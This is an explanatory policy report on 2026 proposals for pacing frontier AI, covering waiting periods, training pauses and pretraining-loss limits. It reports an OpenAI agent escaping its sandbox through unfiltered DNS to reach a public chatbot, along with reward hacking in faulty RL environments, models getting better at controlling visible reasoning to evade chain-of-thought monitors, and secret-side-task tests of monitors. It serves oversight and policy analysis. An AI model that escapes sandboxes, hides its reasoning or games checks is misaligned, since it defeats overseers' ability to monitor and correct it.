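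Mowshowitz expects that if a lab crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, it will change the threshold or otherwise ignore the event. He also expects labs to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds missed, and thinks they have mostly made good release decisions so far. But if a lab can reinterpret a threshold when it gets there, the threshold adds little to the lab's judgment at that moment, when the lab will be under the most pressure to continue.

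### When tests can't rule out danger

Thresholds were easiest to use when models clearly fell short of them, because a lab could show that its model failed at the relevant tasks and carry on. Labs are becoming less able to show this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, notes that Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because models have reached the top of its best task-based tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

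Labs can assume that a model has dangerous abilities and show that their safeguards would contain it, instead of having to prove that it lacks those abilities. Anthropic moved in this direction with Opus 4.6, when it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying only on its judgment that the model was below the threshold. This policy is sensible because it doesn't rely entirely on a test that may be wrong.

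But labs also need evidence that their safeguards work, and so far that evidence is mixed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Mowshowitz points out that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 of Anthropic's test runs, and that the company noticed only when incidents at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Its monitoring could therefore miss other problems too.

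The reply also addresses only part of the worry about research automation. Good security can stop thieves from taking a model, and good monitoring can catch an agent that sabotages an experiment, but neither gives people more time to understand what a lab is building. A lab with excellent safeguards against misuse could still improve its models faster than its staff or any government can follow.

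### The "bare minimum" proposal

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) gives more weight to human understanding than the labs' frameworks do. The proposal came out of a two-day workshop of 20 people, and its authors include researchers at institutions in China, the United States and Canada. It builds on an earlier call by international scientists for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. That call did not specify what meaningful approval would require.

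A lab reaches Clymer and colleagues' first threshold when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers would. This test is far easier to apply than one based on a doubling of progress. If AI makes staff twice as productive, losing it would halve their output. Losing half the staff should reduce output by no more than that, because each remaining person would have more computing power. Anthropic has very likely reached this threshold if METR's estimate is even roughly right.

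By then, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even where agents do the work. They should also be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. Both safeguards have to work even against agents trying to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents can be trusted.

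A lab reaches the second threshold when agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run and help from only a handful of people with general technical skills. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or cause tens of millions of deaths. By that point, labs should promptly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They should also have security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers and the AI systems themselves from taking the software.

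These thresholds are not binding. Clymer and colleagues call them communication tools, not triggers for action. They propose no specific metric for the second threshold because they doubt that anyone can specify the right evidence in advance. They also warned in April 2025 that most of the measures would take more than two years to prepare. If labs had started that month, they would not finish until spring 2027 at the earliest, probably after at least one lab had crossed the first threshold.

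The hardest requirement to meet is that developers should "fully understand" how their models are made and should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. Anthropic plans to log everything and have AI read the logs, which would satisfy the requirement to detect misuse more easily than this one. At the current volume of work, people may not be able to fully understand the process unless the lab slows down or limits which parts of it agents can change.

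## Anthropic's waiting period before a new model may help build the next

A waiting period is a fixed time during which a lab may not use a newly trained model to make later models more capable. It slows research by a set amount, so a lab can apply it without first measuring how much AI is speeding up its research.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before any new Anthropic model may help build the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for frontier developers and said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wants legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access), a speed limit on recursive self-improvement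 (the waiting period), and pacing the frontier of AI as a whole.

### What the wait covers

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a range of activities. At one end, labs have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other, models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of that, and that it would be dangerous for any company to do it. He proposes the waiting period as a way to draw a line somewhere between the two.

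Anthropic's commitment applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The 14 days start when training ends. The proposed law would cover frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Neither quoted phrase includes a number. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's wait would apply to a model that beat all the company's earlier models but trailed a competitor's.

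Safety and security work is exempt from the waiting period, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The exemption is necessary because people can't test a model without using it. But some work is hard to classify. For example, a better method for grading a model's answers might make the next model both more honest and more capable, so someone at Anthropic has to decide whether work on that method counts as safety research.

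All other research can continue during the 14 days. Staff can keep working on more capable models and using older models to help.

### How a fixed wait affects shrinking cycles

Suppose a lab takes 120 days to develop its next generation of models, and each generation halves the time needed for the one after it. Suppose also, for now, that no research happens during a wait. The table shows how many days each generation takes.

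| Generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 134 | 210 |
| 2 | 60 | 74 | 150 |
| 3 | 30 | 44 | 120 |
| 4 | 15 | 29 | 105 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 21.5 | 97.5 |
| Total | 232.5 | 302.5 | 682.5 |

The 14-day wait makes the first cycle only 12% longer, but it nearly triples the fifth. For *n* generations and a wait of *W* days, the total is

240 × (1 − 1/2^*n*) + *nW* days.

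Without a wait, the total stays below 240 days, however many generations follow. A wait sets a minimum length for each cycle, so the lab can produce at most about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. The wait is an artificial version of the bottleneck in Amdahl's law, because AI can't speed it up.

This makes a fixed wait attractive as a precaution. It barely hinders a lab while progress is slow, and it takes effect automatically if progress becomes very fast. Amodei compares it to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", referring to the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear power plant.

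### What changes when the previous model keeps working

In practice, research doesn't stop during the wait, because the lab still has its previous model. If that model does research at a fraction *s* of the new one's speed, then *W* days of its work are worth *sW* days of the new model's, and the wait costs the lab only

*W* × (1 − *s*) days.

A 14-day wait therefore delays development by 7 days if the previous model is half as fast as the new one, and by 1.4 days if it is 90% as fast. The formula holds as long as each wait ends before the next model is finished.

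In the example above, each model is twice as fast as the one before. The total for all five generations is then much lower than if research had stopped:

| Wait | Total if research stops | Total if the previous model keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| None | 232.5 days | 232.5 days |
| 14 days | 302.5 days | 267.5 days |
| 60 days | 532.5 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 682.5 days | 405 days |

The wait also no longer sets a minimum time between generations. With a 90-day wait, the lab finishes its third generation 60 days after its second, while the second is still waiting. The fifth arrives 30 days after the fourth. Several generations can be waiting at once while older models keep building new ones. The wait still guarantees that no model helps build another until 90 days after its own training, so it slows the feedback between generations but doesn't stop it.

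OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks apart. If the law had covered GPT-6 Astra, a 90-day wait would have prevented OpenAI from using it to help build GPT-6.2 Astra, and the company would have had to use an older model.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) make the same argument using a much more detailed model of AI progress, built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) They find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. The example above gives delays of 35 and 127.5 days, but the close match is luck because the example's cycle times are invented.

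Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's own results for two milestones:

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that every incremental improvement to a model triggers the wait, an assumption Lifland calls generous. The two sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

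In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the aim was to slow capabilities enough for risk prevention to keep up, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock quote the passage about the extra time and estimate that the 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

### What the six-week delay did

Anthropic postponed pretraining mainly to better secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) and improve the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident caused the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

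Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both could be right, because Anthropic postponed one training run but carried on with its research, so the run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers learn in the meantime. The company might release its next model weeks late and lose sales, while barely changing when AI becomes dangerous.

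Anthropic also reports fixing security problems and moving staff. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are now following, including several of its most senior capability leads (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Moving them is a real sacrifice for the company, and it may well slow capability research more than the delay itself does.

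Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, says it did both during the delay, and The Straits Times also attributes the fixes to the delay. Constantin and Parekh list the fixes as a measure separate from the delay. The delay had lasted at most a month when Amodei published the 18,000 figure, so some of the work may have started earlier.

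Fixing that many problems probably did make Anthropic's models harder to steal or tamper with. How much harder depends on how serious the problems were, which the total doesn't measure. Anthropic's own models found many of them, so the total partly reflects how much computing the company used to search.

None of this is evidence that people understand Anthropic's models better. Amodei gave alignment as a reason for the delay, but the only relevant figure is the number of staff who moved, which measures effort. A better test would be for researchers to write down how they expect a model to behave in situations they haven't tried, and then check. If their predictions improved after the delay, they would have used the time to learn something about the model.

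The delay comes before pretraining, when the next model doesn't exist yet, so staff can study only its predecessors. The 14-day wait is shorter but comes after training, so it could do more for people's understanding than the delay if they spend those days examining the new model.

### Fourteen days against sixty to ninety

Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström calls Anthropic's wait grossly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations separate today's models from one that Anthropic can't stop, and calculates that six waits of 14 days would delay that model by only 84 days, even if no progress happened during the waits. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its competitors do, and preferably give up the project.

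Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it. He argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Lifland wants a longer wait than Amodei's 60 to 90 days, but considers the 14-day version useful practice. That seems right, because Anthropic will have to work out which projects count as capability research and how to keep a model away from them, and it is better to discover the difficulties now than when a new generation arrives every month.

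Fourteen days is still a short time to test an agent built for long tasks. If a task takes a week, testers can watch the agent do only two in a row before the wait ends. Running many copies at once doesn't show what the agent does in its third week. OpenAI's tests missed the unwanted behaviour of its long-running model, which appeared only when staff began to use it.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, because problems with long tasks, memory and large groups of agents are harder to find quickly. The AI Futures Project has discussed a far stricter rule, under which labs could use only models trained at least nine months earlier for AI research.

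### Small upgrades that never trigger the wait

A lab could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose the law covered any model that scored at least 10% higher than the one before it, and a lab raised its model's score by 3% each month. After a year its model would score about 43% higher, and the lab would never have had to wait.

annawang would compare each new model with the last one to complete its wait, which mostly solves this problem. The fourth upgrade would then be almost 13% better than that model and would trigger the wait. The rule would apply to every checkpoint, meaning any saved copy of a model during or after training, so a lab couldn't put a half-trained model to work by saying that training hadn't finished. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was exempt would face a penalty.

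Regulators would still need an agreed way to measure capability, and many benchmarks no longer work for the strongest models. A law could instead apply the wait to every new checkpoint above some minimum level, whatever its score. This rule would be harder to evade, but labs would also have to wait before using harmless updates and bug fixes.

### Checking that a lab really waits

Outsiders can see when a lab releases a model but not when its researchers start using it, so Anthropic could break its 14-day commitment without anyone outside the company knowing. A manager under pressure could also break it without the chief executive knowing.

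annawang suggests that developers send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the model would change the code. The wait would start on the day the auditor received it. If the lab later used that model for research, the auditor could check how long ago the lab had filed its hash. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident.

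The hash would prevent a lab from backdating a model, but it would not show what the lab did with the model during the wait or whether the lab had trained another without filing it. An auditor would also need records of which models ran on the lab's computers and for what purpose, and getting them would probably require someone with inside access. Even with those records, the auditor would have to decide whether a particular job was exempt safety work.

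### Time that nobody uses

Anthropic's commitment rules out one use of a new model for 14 days, but its wording doesn't require staff to learn anything about the model in that time. A minimum review time for insurance claims has the same weakness, since a doctor can leave the file open and do something else.

Older models also keep producing work for people to check during the wait. In the hypothetical lab with 100 research staff, checking agents' work at OpenAI's October level of use takes 71% of staff time. Over two weeks, that is about 5,700 of 8,000 staff hours, which leaves 2,300 for the staff's own research, their meetings and the new model. The wait gives staff more days before the new model joins in, but it doesn't reduce the time they spend each day checking older models' work.

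The obvious remedy is to require work during the wait. annawang would have developers test a model for the whole period before using it more widely. Amodei's proposed legislation would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts using a new frontier model internally. A stricter rule would make the lab wait at least 14 or 60 days, and longer if it had not yet answered a set of written questions about the model. That would give a safety team more power to hold a model back, but managers would have a reason to keep the questions easy.

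annawang also considered making labs wait before training the next checkpoint, which would come closer to restoring the floor under cycle time. The proposal leaves this out because labs might then save fewer checkpoints for testing. Ideas for better training would also pile up during the wait, and the lab could use them all at once when it ended.

### Losing ground to rivals

A lab that waits alone lets its competitors keep going. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, Constantin reports. Anthropic had also become a public company only weeks earlier, and it needs to keep investors happy. (Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although one morning's trading is little evidence of what investors think of waiting.)

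At today's pace, Anthropic would lose little of its lead by waiting 14 days. Even if each wait set Anthropic back the full two weeks, a rival three months behind would need more than six generations to catch up through the waits alone. If the previous model did research half as fast as the new one, catching up would take about thirteen generations. But if a new generation arrived every month, thirteen would take little more than a year, and Anthropic would be under the most pressure to drop the wait just as the wait began to slow research substantially. This is the best argument for legally requiring the wait at all American frontier labs at once.

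The remaining issue is China, whose models Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind those of American labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei's preferred method is tighter export controls on chips. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although an earlier plan from the same group put international coordination first.

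A lead of 6 to 12 months is probably enough for a 60-day wait, which Gould and Bostock estimate would shorten the lead by about four months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires years of slowdown. The lead is too short for that, so he wants an international agreement.

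## OpenAI's training pause and its proposed limit on pretraining loss

Anthropic says no incident prompted its six-week delay, but OpenAI stopped training its newest models in September 2026 because of an incident. Two months later, OpenAI's leaders proposed that labs plan such stops by agreeing in advance how capable their models may become before people get better at understanding and monitoring them.

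### The September pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent escaped from its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep it off the internet. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the company's disclosure, the agent was looking for information and tried but failed to reach a search engine. It then found that the sandbox didn't properly filter DNS, the system that looks up web addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later and stepped in.

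Five days after the escape, OpenAI announced that it had paused training, evaluation and any tool-using runs of its latest models. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was OpenAI's second pause in three months. The first followed the July attack on Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described work on more secure research environments and wider monitoring. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after July were insufficient.

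OpenAI said it would not resume training until it was confident in additional safeguards, but it gave no date. The pause probably lasted less than eight weeks, because GPT-6.2 Astra was available for outside testing by November 17.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is believable. The agent had escaped during a training run that already penalised such escapes, so OpenAI abandoned the run and planned a new one with more alignment work. The ban on tools also removed the newest models from OpenAI's own research, since agents do nearly everything through tools. Yet OpenAI's researchers used more agents in October than in August, so either the pause was short or older models did the work.

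The pause worked well as a control once someone started it. But it depended on an incident that monitoring could detect and on managers willing to stop training. OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

### Limits agreed in advance

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, Pachocki (2026) proposed limits based mainly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Lower loss means a stronger model, so labs would promise not to train a model whose loss fell below the limit. They could cross it only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. A new limit would then presumably apply.

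According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, the milestone might be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Labs would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims.

Pachocki has good reasons for choosing loss. It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it keeps changing after models have solved nearly all of a benchmark. It can reveal signs of abilities that nobody has tested for, and a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. These reasons appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the debate.

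On November 30, Altman and Brockman made the idea company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and require proof of adequate safeguards at each step. They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They call perplexity, which is loss on another scale, their "closest approximation of model IQ".

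Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* said that pacing should combine action by labs with government measures that make monitoring easier. But the November essay names no government overseer, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

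In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) calls the proposed limit on loss a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is unfair to the idea, since the limit would be a number that a lab either respects or breaks. But OpenAI could train any model it likes next month without contradicting the essay, so the criticism is accurate for now.

### Loss and perplexity

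During pretraining, a model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that really did come next. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave the right ones probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*_*N*, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*) / *N*

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average, 1.386, is the loss, and e^1.386, or 4, is the perplexity. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

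Some reports confuse perplexity with its logarithm, the loss. Stanciuc writes that OpenAI's "perplexity scores" fell from about 0.99 to under 0.8, but perplexity can't be below 1. The published figures are losses, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. The table converts some of them to perplexity, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

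| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

Going from 37% to 47% in four years is more progress than it may look, because the gains multiply over a long text. For a 100-token passage, lowering the loss by 0.23 makes the model's probability for the exact passage about ten billion times higher.

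### What OpenAI's curve shows

OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a loss of about 0.99. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when their loss fell to about 0.76.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

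The change means OpenAI would reach any limit sooner. If labs had agreed on a limit of 0.70 in November, when OpenAI's best model was at 0.732, OpenAI would have reached it in about 17 months at the old rate, compared with about two and a half months at the new one. The shorter period leaves very little time to work out what the monitoring milestone should be.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the curve's figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, and reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. But Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artifact, and the token change came with GPT-4o in 2024, too early to explain a break in 2026.

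A bigger difficulty is that nobody can use the loss curve to predict which abilities will appear next. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Labs can see in hindsight that new mathematics appeared at a loss of 0.76, but they don't know what will appear at 0.70. The first limit they choose will therefore be a guess about which loss is dangerous, however precisely they can measure it.

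### Gains that loss doesn't register

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

First, pretraining loss doesn't measure any gains from later reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws mostly on private benchmarks. According to the reference note *Epoch AI*, the internal version's scores aren't directly comparable with those on the public index.

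| Model | Pretraining loss, on its own lab's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly equal pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o because OpenAI trained it to reason through problems. A loss limit of 0.89 would even have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

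In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. The study used open-weight models, whose loss outsiders can calculate because anyone can download the weights. Among reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading labs, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

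Halving the rate of progress would still be a large slowdown. METR put Anthropic's progress at 1.9 times its historical rate, so halving it would return it to roughly the old pace. But Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies neatly to closed models, particularly if a cap forces labs to improve by other means. A lab that can't use better pretraining would move its researchers and chips to reinforcement learning, and progress there would probably speed up.

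### How a lab could game the limit

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a lab can make its loss look worse without making its product worse. 机器之心 lists several methods from his post. A lab could change how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) near the end of training. It could train towards an extra objective besides next-token prediction, or use a different kind of text generator. It could also let the format of the test data drift away from what the model saw in training. Customers never see the loss, so a bad figure does the lab almost no harm. To look weak on a capability index, the lab would have to sell a weaker model or lie about its test results, and an auditor could catch that lie more easily.

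*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be highly capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur in text.

Anyone would spot that trick, but a milder version would also work. If a model gives a probability of one in a million to tokens that make up 1% of the test text, its loss rises by up to 0.14, because −ln(0.000001) is about 13.8 and 1% of that is 0.138. That increase would hide almost all of OpenAI's improvement from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Brief further training could then restore the probabilities of those tokens.

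Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training algorithms and data, and give the model some extra training to see whether hidden abilities emerge. They also note that gaming isn't always easy to distinguish from ordinary research. For example, a lab might have a good reason to train its model to predict several tokens at once, but its loss would then not be comparable with its earlier figures.

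Kaplan is right about the incentive, but a limit is still useful if a lab can evade it only with effort and some risk of exposure. It would also be harder to reinterpret than Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

### Whether reinforcement learning is the more dangerous route

The third drawback Kaplan lists is that a cap on pretraining would push labs to apply more intense reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. "That may be a more dangerous path," he writes. Reinforcement learning can reward cheating that the grader doesn't detect. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has linked some of its recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

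Kaplan's evidence comes from four models that went through the same later training. In automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Models with stronger base models behaved better. He thinks a stronger base model learns the intended lesson from alignment training more readily.

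He calls this preliminary, and it is weak evidence because it covers only four models from one company. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be part of why it behaved best.

OpenAI is more worried that lower loss lets models do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, which gives chain-of-thought monitors less to read. It has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was somewhat less legible. Kaplan concedes this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But he argues that better pretraining also improves the models doing the monitoring, and that capping only pretraining is the riskier choice overall.

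Neither lab has shown which danger is greater, but both are reasons not to limit only one stage of training. Pachocki did propose "other measurements" alongside perplexity. If those include a test of the finished model, much of Kaplan's first objection also no longer applies.

### Why two labs' losses can't be compared

By Anthropic's figures, Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. The two models are close in ability, at 179.4 and 176.4 on Anthropic's index, so most of the gap in loss must come from how it was measured. For the index, Anthropic tested its own model in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's in its public one.

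Each lab tests on its own private code, and some code is much easier to predict. A codebase full of standard, repetitive files would give any model a low loss.

Labs also split text into tokens differently. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total loss of 250. If one splits the page into 250 tokens and the other uses longer tokens and needs only 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

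Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set. The third party would have to keep the test set secret, because a lab that trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. It would also need access to each lab's base models, which labs guard closely. Pachocki acknowledges that even publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands.

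Until a shared test exists, each lab could promise not to improve on its own current loss by more than a fixed amount. This would require no comparison between labs, but it would keep them in their present order. The leader would like that, but a lab six months behind would have little reason to sign.

### Progress that piles up behind a limit

A limit on loss would stop labs from training a better base model, but their researchers or agents would keep discovering better algorithms that the labs couldn't yet use. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang. When the limit ends, or when someone breaks it or steals the algorithms, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the original trend.

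If the labs held their loss steady for a year while OpenAI's algorithms kept improving at the current rate, the first model after the limit could have a loss 0.156 lower in a single step, more than the whole improvement from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. People would have had a year to study the old model, but no practice with the models in between. Lowering the limit in small steps, with a period of study after each, would make the change less abrupt.

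AI could also make the overhang grow faster. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki expects AI to help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party ruled on disputes. A delay is worth having unless the later catch-up does more damage than the extra time prevents. If people lift the limit gradually, the overhang might never be released all at once. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a version that restricts pretraining research as well as large training runs.

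### Kaplan's fuller set of measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. He thinks it is a better guide than the computing power used in a training run. He would also track the capability of finished models, on an index like Anthropic's; how well models can evade monitoring, using tests designed for that purpose; how much AI is speeding up AI research; and how much of the work still has a person in the loop. To make these measures effective, he relies on embedded evaluators, which both companies have promised to accept, and on a waiting period before a new model joins capability research.

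Lorica also wants people to watch AI's share of model development, and whether monitoring is improving, at least as closely as model performance. These measures relate most closely to human understanding but are the least developed. Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude led depends partly on Claude's own ratings, whereas a model's loss is simple to calculate.

### What a monitoring milestone could be

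"Better understanding" is too vague a milestone for deciding when labs may cross a limit, because any lab could claim to have reached it. The milestone should be defined by a test that a lab could fail.

The simplest test would be to plant misbehaviour in agents' work and count how often the monitors catch it. By the rule of three, a monitor that catches all of 300 independent cases probably misses fewer than 1% of cases like them. Some of the misbehaving agents should be trying to avoid detection, and outsiders should choose the cases, since a lab would tend to plant the faults it already knows how to find.

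A harder test would give a model an ordinary task and a secret second one, then measure the longest secret task it can finish before the monitor detects it. This fits OpenAI's worry about models that do more without writing out their reasoning. A lab might have to show that its monitors detect a secret task well before the model could copy its own weights or switch off a safeguard. It would also need to show that people act on the alarm. In September, OpenAI's reviewers received the alarm within about 18 minutes of the escape, which is a useful benchmark for the speed of a good system.

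Labs have to pass any such test with models above the floor before they can build one below it, so a monitor that catches everything GPT-6.2 Astra tries may miss what its successor can do. Labs should therefore repeat the test on the new model before using it for research, and stop using the model if the monitors fail.

### A ceiling on capability with automated research below it

Even if the labs solved all of these problems and held their models at today's loss, they could still automate the rest of their research. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter AI despite the cap.

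Even if that proved wrong, the limit would apply to how capable each model is, not to how many copies work at once, so a lab could keep adding agents until its staff could no longer check their work.

A ceiling would help reviewers if it kept the base model the same for a year, instead of letting it change every few months. They could learn where the model tends to go wrong, and a record built up under staged autonomy would stay relevant for longer. Further reinforcement learning could still change how the model behaves, so the benefit would depend on limiting that stage too. Even then, reviewers would have no more time to check their agents.

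## Limiting the computing power spent on automated research

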